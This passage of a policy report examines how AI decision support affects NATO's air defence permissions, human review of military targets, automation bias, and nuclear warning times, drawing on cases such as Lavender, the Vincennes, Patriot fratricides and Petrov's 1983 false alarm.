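| Wider powers for fighters over the Baltic states | Ten months |
| New air defence plan taking effect | About a year |
| Shooting down drones over Ukraine | No agreement by 1 December 2026 |

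NATO fighters had patrolled the Baltic states since 2004, mainly to identify and escort Russian aircraft. In June 2026, *ЗМІ* (2026), published by the Ukrainian outlet Європейська правда, relayed a report that members wanted to give the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR) more freedom to shoot down drones. At the Ankara summit in July, members turned the Baltic patrol into an air defence mission whose crews can destroy threatening drones, according to InternetUA's *Винищувачі НАТО отримали дозвіл збивати повітряні цілі* (2026). Lithuania's president, Gitanas Nausėda, argued that the old mission was a peacetime one and that the present situation was not entirely peaceful.

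Violations continued, and the Council met on 12 August to discuss new ones in Poland and Romania (NATO, 2026). In September, *Top U.S. Air Force Officer In Europe Implementing New NATO Air Defense* (Altman, 2026) described how the new air defence plan, the first rewrite of the standing plan in decades, was being put into practice.

NATO members still disagree about shooting down drones and missiles over Ukraine before they reach the border. B.T.'s *Nato-lande er uenige om nedskydning af droner over Ukraine* (2026) reports that Mark Rutte, the secretary general, confirmed this shortly after three Russian missiles entered Polish airspace on 20 November. A cruise missile flying at 800 kilometres an hour covers 100 kilometres in seven and a half minutes, so permission to fire that far forward would more than double a short warning. NATO crews would also be firing at Russian weapons over a country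 at war with Russia. Governments can use radar data to work out how many minutes they would gain and still disagree about whether the gain is worth that risk.

Ballistic missiles leave allies even less time to consult. In March 2026 NATO's defences destroyed a couple of missiles that Iran had fired towards Turkey. Lin-Greenberg writes that when NATO first planned such defences, it considered authorising commanders in advance because allies could not consult one another within a missile's flight time. Governments find it easier to give this permission in advance than permission to attack, because an interceptor threatens far fewer people.

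### Ukraine's borrowed intelligence and permissions

Ukraine is outside NATO and orders its own attacks, but Western suppliers have set conditions on how it uses their longest-range missiles. The United States supplied HIMARS rocket launchers in 2022 on the understanding that Ukraine would not fire them into Russia. In May 2024 President Biden allowed strikes just across the border from Kharkiv. That November he allowed attacks inside Russia with ATACMS, a missile that can reach about 300 kilometres.

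Ukraine asked for months for permission to fire ATACMS into Russia, and first did so on 19 November 2024, two days after news that Washington had agreed. Biden had worried about Russian retaliation, so in this case the delay came from a lack of political will in Washington. The delay also made the permission less useful. American officials said in September that Russia had already moved most of the aircraft that dropped glide bombs on Ukraine out of the missile's range.

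An ally can also withdraw its help. In early March 2025, days after President Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky quarrelled in the White House, the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine. The satellite company Maxar also cut off Ukrainian users of an American government imagery service. Sharing resumed about a week later, after the two countries held talks on 11 March. During that week Russian troops advanced quickly in Kursk, the Russian region that Ukraine had partly occupied. The pause probably made it harder for Ukraine to find targets there, but the Russian offensive had begun earlier, so it is unclear how much ground Ukraine lost because of the pause.

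Ukraine's own software, such as Delta, kept working throughout, but it no longer received American images to analyse. European governments have since tried to fill the gap. In January 2026 President Emmanuel Macron said France was supplying two-thirds of Ukraine's foreign intelligence, a share that outsiders cannot check.

An ally can also withdraw permission without announcing it. In August 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that a Pentagon review procedure had kept Ukraine from firing ATACMS missiles into Russia since the spring. The procedure also covered British Storm Shadow missiles because they relied on American targeting data, so Ukraine needed American as well as British approval to use them.

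### Maven and PM-ADM

NATO bought its version of the Maven Smart System from Palantir on 25 March 2025, six months after setting out what it needed, which is very fast for the alliance. The system serves Allied Command Operations, which consists of SACEUR's headquarters and those below it. It can speed up their staff work, but it gives SACEUR no new authority over national troops.

A different project, Political-Military Assisted Decision Making (PM-ADM), is meant for the earlier warning stage. Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command that develops new methods, describes how it should work in *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The software continuously processes reports from older military systems and public sources. It compares them with an ontology, a structured map of what NATO cares about and how those things are connected, and adds any new fact that seems to matter.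 It then draws inferences, looks for gaps in its knowledge and proposes ways to fill them. The aim is to detect small signs that look harmless individually but dangerous together.

If it works, PM-ADM could connect Hodges's port strike with a cyberattack and unusual train movements before a busy analyst did, but the command gives no results for it. The only measured gain in the same account is for AI FELIX, which cut the time needed to sort incoming documents by 80%. A clerk can check whether a document was sorted correctly, but the ontology behind PM-ADM involves political choices. Polish and Hungarian officials might disagree about whether a given Russian action threatens NATO's interests at all, and whoever writes the ontology settles part of that disagreement before the Council meets.

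### When allies' software disagrees

At an intelligence conference in 2026, Major General Paul Lynch described two national AI models that were trained on different data and produced conflicting reports. According to ClearanceJobs, he believes this is already happening. Officials then have to ask about each model's training data and confidence level, and decide which report to believe. Human analysts who disagree can sit down together and explain their reasoning, but officials cannot get a comparable explanation from a neural network, and its owner may refuse to reveal the training data.

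Lin-Greenberg argued in 2020 that AI would shorten the time allies have to debate while giving them something new to debate. He cites a 2018 survey in which 43% of people in Turkey and 40% in Poland trusted AI, compared with 25% in the United States and 21% in Canada. The survey covered the public and predates today's models, so it is weak evidence of what ministers would do now. In later experiments with American national security practitioners, which he presented at the Cato Institute, he found that the use of AI by either side significantly affected their decisions in a crisis. The experiments did not measure how long allies take to reach agreement.

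If all 32 governments saw the same Maven picture, some of these disputes would disappear, because they would have one count of Russian tanks instead of several. But their agreement would be weaker evidence that the count was right than it seemed, since they would all be relying on a single source. Lin-Greenberg also warns that an enemy could insert false data into the least protected member's files and mislead the whole alliance.

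He suggests secure multiparty computation as one technical remedy. It lets software combine several countries' data without showing any country the others' contributions, which could persuade cautious agencies to take part. It would also hide whether five agencies had submitted the same satellite photograph, unless the system recorded where each item first came from.

Common standards would help, but CSIS's *Calibrating NATO’s Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support* points out that NATO cannot enforce them on its members. Lynch wants shared labels for data and standard documentation for models. He also remembers that early in the war in Ukraine, officers shared intelligence faster than the rules allowed because they had worked together for years and trusted one another.

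Shared AI assessments will probably help allies agree faster on observable facts, such as whether a brigade has left its base. They are likely to help much less with disputes about intentions. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, France and the United States could both see the Russian army but disagreed about what Russia would do with it.

*How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) recommends that members agree in advance on what would trigger a response and authorise commanders to respond when time is short. This would move much of the argument into peacetime, as Finland's laws do. Members would also have to agree on what counts as proof that a trigger has occurred. If two governments' models give different results, the Council would have to seek consensus again, with less time than before.

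## What human approval is worth when time is short

American officials usually answer concerns about AI in targeting by saying that a person makes the final decision. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that Admiral Cooper has said so about CENTCOM's strikes on Iran, and KTVZ, an Oregon television station, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators "AI is not making lethal decisions". But a person makes the final decision whether an officer studies a file for an hour or glances at it for ten seconds. Even the politicians who oversee the Pentagon may not know which is more common. In NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*, Mike Rogers, the chair of the House Armed Services Committee, says he lacks the detail to know whether a person always approves strikes and is "not looking for detail like that."

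### What a reviewer needs

A person has meaningful human control over an attack if they understand the decision, have time to judge it and can refuse or stop it. In a June 2026 letter to Congress described by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, a coalition similarly asked for an operator with "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment".

Suppose an officer has to approve the attack on the vehicle beside the barn. The officer must be able to see the dated photographs and intercepts as well as the software's label. They must understand the software's limits, for example that it has processed few images of launchers under camouflage nets. They need enough time, skill and outside information to find an error, such as a fuel hose where the missile should be. They must be able to refuse without harming their career, and to stop the attack if something changes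 after they approve it.

An officer can lose any of these abilities and still sign the approval. A target may be labelled "launcher, 95%" while the photograph's date is in another system or above the officer's security clearance. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's finding that people tend to judge from the information in front of them and treat the rest as if it did not exist. The officer is shown a list of proposed targets but has to search for reasons to remove one.

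Long shifts make errors harder to find. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more after the first half-hour. Rare errors are also easier to miss. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered images for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

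If targeting staff had the same miss rates, better software would reduce the value of their approval. If the software got 100 of 1,000 targets wrong, the reviewer would catch 84 of the errors and miss 16. If it got only ten wrong, the reviewer would catch seven and miss three. A headquarters with the more accurate software would be much safer, but nearly all of the improvement would come from the software.

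Skill can fade too. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, list de-skilling, automation bias and confirmation bias among the limits on human control. An officer who has never built a target file by hand may not recognize a bad one.

Pressure for output mostly makes it harder for operators to refuse a recommendation. Amoroso and colleagues note that an operator who wrongly overrides the software will take the blame personally, whereas one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the software. Approving is therefore safer for the operator's career, and a commander who counts approved targets adds to the pressure to approve. If the operator has doubts later, the rocket may already have been launched.

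### Gospel and Lavender

The most detailed public claims of superficial review come from Israel's war in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The journalist Yuval Abraham described two Israeli AI systems in reports for +972 Magazine and Local Call in November 2023 and April 2024. Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender marks people as suspected militants. Abraham relied largely on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, six of them for the report on Lavender.

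| Claim | Who made it | Reply or other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output in Gaza rose from 50 targets a year to 100 a day | Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, about the 2021 war | He added that the military attacked half of them |
| Staff had no time to examine targets in depth, and superiors judged them by the number they produced | An unnamed source | The military says analysts check every target |
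| Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people | Unnamed officers | The military calls it a database, not a list of people it may attack |
| An officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man | One unnamed officer, about his own work | The military says analysts must examine each target independently |
| About 10% of the people marked were errors | Unnamed officers, citing a check of a sample | The military denies using AI to identify militants |

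Amoroso and colleagues attribute the jump to 100 targets a day to unnamed sources, but Kochavi gave the figure openly in a 2023 interview. The figure is therefore the best supported of these claims, though it does not measure how carefully anyone reviewed the targets.

The 20-second claim is much weaker evidence of general practice, because it is one person's description of his own work. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite later reporting by The Washington Post and conclude that early accounts of operators having only seconds were probably wrong. They argue that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. Both accounts could be true, because an officer has little left to check once a commander has decided that a high score is enough to treat someone as a militant. The military's April 2024 reply to The Guardian does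 not settle the matter, because it describes what analysts must do but not how long they took.

Checking whether the target is a man would catch one kind of error, but it would not rule out a man who shares a militant's name or uses a phone that once belonged to one. If 10% of the 37,000 entries were wrong, the list contained 3,700 misidentified people. The share of attacks that hit the wrong person may differ from 10%, because the military did not attack everyone on the list and other checks may have removed some errors.

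Amoroso and colleagues distinguish inherent time pressure, such as that of an incoming missile, from induced time pressure, which commanders create by expecting people to keep up with software. Much of the alleged pressure in Gaza was induced. Reviewing a list of 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and 18,500 hours at half an hour each. A hundred reviewers working eight hours a day could finish the longer review in about 23 days. Such a list does not impose a deadline as an incoming missile does, though the delay would have had a military disadvantage, because some people on the list might have fought or moved in the meantime.

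Amoroso and colleagues argue that the reported practice broke the duty to take precautions in attack, and that Israel accepted the near certainty of hitting people it had no right to attack. Their conclusion depends on the officers' accounts being accurate. If they are, human approval of each target protected very few people.

### An airliner and two fighter aircraft

Weapon crews had trouble combining their own judgement with a machine's output long before Lavender. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its captain, Will Rogers, had less than four minutes between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

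Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and that the crew rejected this output. That goes slightly further than the Navy's investigation, which found that the system's data were correct. The data showed the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, yet crew members told the captain that an F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship. One operator had probably picked up a military signal from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the airport the airliner had just left. The ship's large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing, so operators had to compare successive altitude readings on a small screen.

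Captain Rogers had the authority to hold his fire, but he was relying on people who had misread the evidence. One officer did call out that the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers acknowledged the remark, but nobody had the job of following it up.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both men aboard, Kevin Main and David Williams. The Patriot's software had wrongly classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the battery got no friendly reply to its electronic challenge. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide. The British inquiry found that they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

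On 2 April Patriots shot down an American F/A-18 near Karbala, killing its pilot, Nathan White. The system had falsely detected a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* that an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready but did not intend to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

A Defense Science Board task force later criticised the Patriot's largely automatic operation and the training that taught operators to trust it. It also noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 missions past as many as 60 batteries, so even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen somewhere. But the batteries also engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and probably destroyed them all, so switching off the automation would also have led to deaths.

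Telling crews to trust the machine more might have saved the airliner, but not the Tornado. An independent check of the aircraft's height and path could have helped in both cases. On the Vincennes, someone could have read out the altitude from the screen. The Patriot crew needed data from another radar, but they had limited contact with headquarters because the battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived.

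### Experiments with cadets and the public

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for both kinds of error. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy by the shape of their wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they judged ten aircraft, with either ten or seven seconds for each. They answered, received advice that the researchers attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random, and in some rounds participants received none.

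People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and that bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their own understanding. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so the study provides little evidence about real experts.

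Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The figures for wrong and correct advice come from the easier rounds, in which the picture contained enough information to check the answer.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
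| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds where it was wrong (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Changed answer when told the adviser had extensive testing | 8.5% | 11.7% |
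| Changed answer when told the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI explain the difference. But in their model, neither a participant's background in AI nor their practice score predicted the errors, so it is unclear why the cadets made fewer of them.

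The figures of about 45% are probably misleading as evidence of undue distrust, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Only about half of the advice was correct, so 45% of all rounds is around 90% of the rounds with correct advice. The study seems to count participants who already had the right answer, and so had nothing to change, as having rejected the advice. Kahn and colleagues call the measure narrow and acknowledge that it can't separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer. The Vincennes incident is better evidence that undue distrust can lead to deaths.

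The cadets also took into account how well tested the adviser was said to be. That is usually sensible, but in the experiment a "tested" adviser was wrong as often as an untested one. A supplier's assurances could sway a careful officer in the same way.

Real reviewers also work under conditions that the experiment left out. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, no lives were at stake, and the cadets earned a small course bonus for finishing it, whatever their score. It also tested only errors of commission, in which someone follows bad advice. Errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm, can be more common. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. Students with an automated aid missed 41% of the events it failed to flag, while students without the aid missed 3% of those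 events.

Kahn and colleagues also cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A commander therefore cannot assume that a good safety record makes the human check dependable.

### Testing the safeguards

A minimum review time is the simplest safeguard against a 20-second check, and a large headquarters could spend half an hour on each target even at the sustained pace of the Iran campaign. But a tired officer could open a file and wait out the time without reviewing it. Requiring particular actions, such as opening the newest image and writing down its date, would be more useful. There seems to be no public trial of either rule in targeting.

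A cap on the number of targets per reviewer is another way to address the same problem. If the software limits each reviewer to 16 half-hour files in an eight-hour shift, the commander has to find another reviewer or postpone any further targets, which makes the shortage visible to someone who can fix it. However, a commander in a hurry may appoint untrained reviewers. Neither a cap nor a timer suits air defence.

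Reviewers use scarce time better when they spend more of it on targets where a strike could do more harm. A radar in an empty desert needs less scrutiny than a building in a town. But somebody has to sort the targets first, usually using the same data that may be wrong. The Minab school was listed as a naval building, so it would have received too little scrutiny under a rule that relied on that description. Old evidence should be a reason for a longer review, even when the file suggests little risk to civilians.

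A second reviewer helps only if that person can reach a different answer. In another experiment, Skitka and colleagues found that crews of two were as likely as people working alone to follow a faulty aid or to miss what it failed to flag. Telling participants about automation bias in advance reduced the first kind of error but not the second. A better arrangement would be to give the second officer the photographs without the software's label and ask what they show.

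The first officer could also commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs of this kind with 199 people in 2021. The designs reduced overreliance on AI more than simple explanations of its advice did, but participants liked them least. A military that chooses software by user preference may therefore get the less safe version.

Software could also act as the second reviewer by looking for reasons not to strike, as in the proposed cross-checks against public maps. Its developers should measure it by the errors it finds. An officer who treated the absence of a warning as clearance would risk missing a problem the software hadn't flagged, as the cockpit students did.

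Officers also need to be able to say no. A headquarters can record each refusal with its reason, make refusing as quick as approving, and let someone outside the chain of command examine overruled objections. These records protect a reviewer only if the people who decide promotions do not treat refusals as lost output. The officers quoted by +972 said their superiors counted targets. Another experiment by Skitka and colleagues suggests that the choice of measure matters, because students who had to account for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer automation errors than others.

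If circumstances change after a strike is rightly approved, a late abort can still prevent a mistake. Drone crews can steer some laser-guided missiles into empty ground in the last seconds, and operators can redirect newer versions of the Tomahawk in flight. Late aborts work best if the person watching the target is allowed to stop the attack without asking permission.

Commanders can also measure whether the review works. A high approval rate alone doesn't show this, since approving 99% of targets is correct if 99% are sound. Airports test X-ray operators by inserting images of weapons into scans of real bags. A headquarters could add 50 false files to the queue and remove them before anyone could act on them. If reviewers caught 20, their catch rate would be about 40%, give or take 14 percentage points, and the commander would know roughly how much protection their approval provides.

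### Control or command

Some specialists think that checking each action is the wrong aim. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that meaningful human control assumes machines have little autonomy and amounts to micromanagement. They want commanders to treat autonomous systems more like subordinate units. The idea comes from mission command, which the Prussian army developed in the nineteenth century and NATO has adopted. Under mission command, the commander states the purpose, assigns roles, sets limits and monitors the result, while subordinates decide how to achieve it.

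In the barn example, a commander working this way would set limits the day before instead of studying the photograph. The commander might authorise attacks on launchers in the region if two types of sensor identified them, but never within 300 metres of an occupied house. The staff and their machines would then act within those limits. This lets the commander make the judgement while there is time to think. It resembles NATO's practice of approving categories of target in advance, and it may be the only workable form of control over a defence against dozens of missiles.

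Mission command depends on subordinates who understand why the commander gave an order and notice when it no longer makes sense. A lieutenant who sees children beside the launcher can work out that the commander would not want the attack. Software may follow the 300-metre rule exactly and still attack a launcher parked beside a school bus on an open road. Hepworth and colleagues themselves judge that several principles of mission command apply to machines only in some contexts. A court can also punish the lieutenant for an unlawful attack.

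A mistake in the limits affects every attack made under them. The British inquiry into the Tornado found that the Patriot's rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered weapons from around the world and were too broad for the threat from Iraq. Someone had set those rules long before the crew had its one minute to decide. Lavender is a more disturbing example, if the reports are right. Officers said that the military began relying on its lists after a sample showed about 90% accuracy. Commanders decided to accept that accuracy, and their decision left the officer at the screen with 20 seconds of work.

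Checking a random sample of targets can show how often the software is wrong, but not which of the unchecked targets are wrong. If 100 of 1,000 targets are errors, checking a random 100 will find about ten and miss about 90. The law requires feasible checks for each attack, so a commander cannot comply just by setting good limits in advance. For an AI-DSS, where a person has to approve each target, such limits work best as an addition to individual review.

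The United Nations group of experts on autonomous weapons has also moved away from the older phrase and now uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control". That wording can cover both approaches, which may help governments agree on a text but leaves them to argue later about what a particular context requires.

### The September hearing and the House bill

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told members human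 approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control. Human Rights Watch had argued in June, in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), that decision support can degrade human judgement even when a person formally makes the decision.

None of the five was a serving commander. Retired commanders had argued to Task & Purpose earlier in the year that AI supports the kill chain without controlling it. David Deptula, the air campaign planner, said the standard is whether commanders and operators "retain appropriate human judgment over the use of force". Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety researcher, told Democracy Now! that the line between decision support and autonomous weapons is superficial in practice if the person only rubber-stamps the output.

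Deptula and Khlaaf could accept the same test, because his standard is not met wherever her description is accurate. They disagree mostly about facts. The Pentagon could help resolve the disagreement by publishing, for each campaign, the median review time per target, the share of proposals that officers refused, and the results of tests with false files. These figures would reveal little about any single target.

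A more specific proposal came on 17 July, when three House members from both parties introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. The bill would bar intentionally lethal strikes by AI-enabled weapons "without meaningful human oversight or a human decision-maker in the loop", according to *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026) adds that the Pentagon would have to identify who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending such uses of force. The commentary warns that the answer "cannot be reduced to who clicks last". The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January.

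According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), the bill would also require commanders, for five years, to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. This is closer to a real safeguard than a signature requirement because commanders would have to check the target against different evidence. But a source that does not use AI can still be outdated or wrong, as the official target database was at Minab.

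## Short decision times and the risk of escalation

A headquarters that slows its target reviews gives up some tempo. In a crisis between two armed states, each government also has to consider what its opponent could do during the delay. If both fear they will lose the war by waiting, each shortens its decision time, which leaves both with less time to notice an error, send a signal or negotiate.

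### How haste spreads

In a hypothetical case, the staffs of two neighbouring states each need 30 minutes to confirm that an air raid is real. One state buys missiles that can reach the other's air bases in ten minutes. The threatened government can no longer wait for a full check, so it allows its base commanders to counter-attack after five minutes of warning. Its neighbour finds out and gives its own commanders the same power. Neither government wants a war, but staff on both sides now have five minutes to recognise a faulty radar reading, and the two leaders may need longer than that to reach each other by telephone.

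Alerts can also set each other off. If each alert has a 50% chance of provoking one on the other side, a single false alarm leads to two alerts on average. At 90%, it leads to ten. The average is 1 / (1 − r), where r is the chance that one alert provokes the next. A short deadline raises r because staff have less time to investigate and so recognise fewer of the other side's alerts as precautions.

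CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the fear that faster machines will cause "flash wars" of this kind. The term echoes the flash crash of May 2010, when automated trading helped wipe hundreds of billions of dollars off American shares within minutes. Prices began to recover after a safeguard at a Chicago exchange halted trading in one important contract for five seconds, but nobody can impose a similar pause on two armies.

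The spiral occurs only when several conditions hold at once. Waiting must be dangerous, usually because a first strike could destroy the forces that would retaliate. Each side's defensive preparations must look like preparations to attack. Finding an error must take longer than the deadline allows, and the action must be hard to undo. Removing one condition may be enough to stop the spiral. For example, if the threatened state spreads its aircraft over 20 airfields, missiles that arrive in ten minutes can no longer destroy them all, and its commanders can go back to a 30-minute check.

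A fast-moving conflict between nuclear powers can stay under control. In May 2025 Indian aircraft and missiles struck deep inside Pakistan, and the conflict escalated quickly, as Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes. The fighting ended after four days, when senior officers of the two armies agreed to a ceasefire by telephone.

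Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, explains how speed in conventional war could affect decisions about nuclear weapons. A government that expects to lose within hours may adopt launch on warning, which means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before any warhead lands. It may also authorize subordinates in advance to use nuclear weapons. But Horowitz notes that war plans already allow for conventional defeat and that leaders dislike giving up control over nuclear use. He concedes that there is too little evidence to settle the question.

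### Thirty minutes of nuclear warning

A missile launched from Russia would take about half an hour to reach the United States. The following timetable simplifies public accounts of American practice, and the exact minutes are assumptions.

| Minutes after launch | Stage | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Detection | Satellites pick up the heat of the rocket engines |
| 1–4 | Assessment | Duty crews check their sensors and report how confident they are |
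| 4–8 | Conference | A call connects warning officers, senior commanders and the president |
| 8–20 | Decision | The president hears the options and chooses, while ground radars start to confirm or contradict the satellites |
| 20–25 | Launch | The Pentagon confirms the president's identity and sends the order, and crews fire the land-based missiles |
| About 30 | Impact | The first warheads land |

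The president has 12 minutes to decide in this timeline, which is a generous estimate. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast could land in about 12 minutes, but the stages before and after the president's decision alone take 13. In that case, the president could launch before impact only if officials skipped a stage.

Software that classified the satellite data in seconds might cut the assessment from three minutes to 30 seconds. The president would then have 14.5 minutes instead of 12, or a minute and a half in the submarine case. The main argument for AI in nuclear warning is that fast detection can leave more time for judgement.

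Amoroso and colleagues doubt that the president would end up with more time. A system with an excellent test record may still be wrong about a particular alarm, it can make mistakes that no person would make, and it often cannot explain its output. Somebody therefore has to check the output, which may take longer than the time the software saved. Horowitz adds that developers would have to train such a system on simulated attacks, because there are no real ones to learn from.

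The check matters more because real attacks are rare. Suppose a warning system produces one false alarm a year, and the chance of a real attack in any year is one in 1,000. Even if the system never misses an attack, only about one alarm in 1,000 is genuine. A severe crisis would raise that share, but the president could not work out by how much from accuracy figures alone.

Whether AI saves time therefore depends partly on the job it does. Software that only raises the alarm sooner leaves people to check it, but software that collected the raw readings from every satellite and radar and showed which of them disagreed could make that check faster.

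### Forces that can wait

A president who can retaliate after the warheads land does not have to decide within 12 minutes. American submarines carry more than half of the country's deployed strategic warheads, and an enemy would struggle to find the submarines at sea. The president could wait for proof of an attack before ordering them to fire, as long as someone with the authority to give the order survived and could reach them. Most of the time pressure comes from missiles in fixed silos, because an attacker knows where they are.

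AI could weaken this reassurance by finding forces that could once hide. The skills that let an alliance track a conventional launcher beside a barn could also help it track nuclear ones. Suppose a country has 40 mobile nuclear launchers, and an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each, independently of the others. On average four survive, and the chance of destroying all 40 is 1.5%. If the chance for each launcher rises to 99%, the chance of destroying all 40 rises to 67%, and the country's leaders have much more reason to fire early.

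Horowitz thinks success on that scale is a long way off. An attacker would have to track every launcher at the same moment, pass on the locations and hit them all before they moved. Submarines are even harder to follow, because small underwater drones have little power and radio signals travel badly through water. But leaders may fear for their launchers before anyone can destroy them all. He expects countries with the least confidence in their ability to retaliate, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, to be most tempted by automation.

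The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, for a similar reason. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and could not reach the leadership, it passed the power to launch to officers in a bunker. This could also have reduced the pressure on leaders to fire early, since they knew that retaliation did not depend on their survival. But it carried the risk that a false detection and a broken communications link would coincide.

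### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command, showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not on board. Officers checked the raw data from the satellites and radars, which showed no missiles, and concluded after about six minutes that the alarm was false. Data from a test scenario had got into the live computer system.

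The sensors had worked throughout, and the error arose between them and the screens. The officers found it because they could look at the original data as well as the processed picture. Six minutes would have left time for a presidential decision in the timetable above, but it is half the flight time of a missile from a nearby submarine. The false alarm also worried the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, who later complained to President Carter about it.

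Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, described another false alarm. An aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, with a phone call at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. By Gates's account, Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when the aide rang again to say that other sensors showed nothing. The time of the call fits a June 1980 alarm, caused by a faulty computer chip, better than the 1979 alarm that people often link to the story.

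The Soviet case was harder because the sensor itself was wrong. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren went off in a bunker near Moscow and the word "Launch" appeared on a screen (World Economic Forum, 2018). The satellite system indicated one American missile and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real.

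Petrov reported a malfunction. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he knew the satellite system was new and unreliable. Ground radars had not confirmed the launches, though they could not have detected the missiles that early. He later said he had been only about half sure. Investigators concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm.

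Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. That may overstate the danger, since his superiors would also have had to believe the report, and the radars would have shown no missiles. But a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and relations with Washington were very bad, so the leadership might not have waited for radar confirmation.

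An AI system that compared NORAD's screens with its sensors would probably have caught the 1979 error at once. In 1983, software that used only satellite data might have repeated the false alarm with more confidence. Petrov's best reason for doubting the alarm was his belief that a government would start a war with many missiles, which did not come from the satellite data. That belief could also be wrong if an attacker deliberately began with a few missiles to destroy the command system.

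### The airliner over Tehran

Air defence crews can have far less time. On 8 January 2020 Iran's Revolutionary Guard shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American troops in Iraq about four hours earlier, in revenge for the killing of General Qassem Soleimani, and its crews were expecting retaliation. The Guard's aerospace commander said that the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile, could not reach his command because of a communications problem, and had ten seconds to decide.

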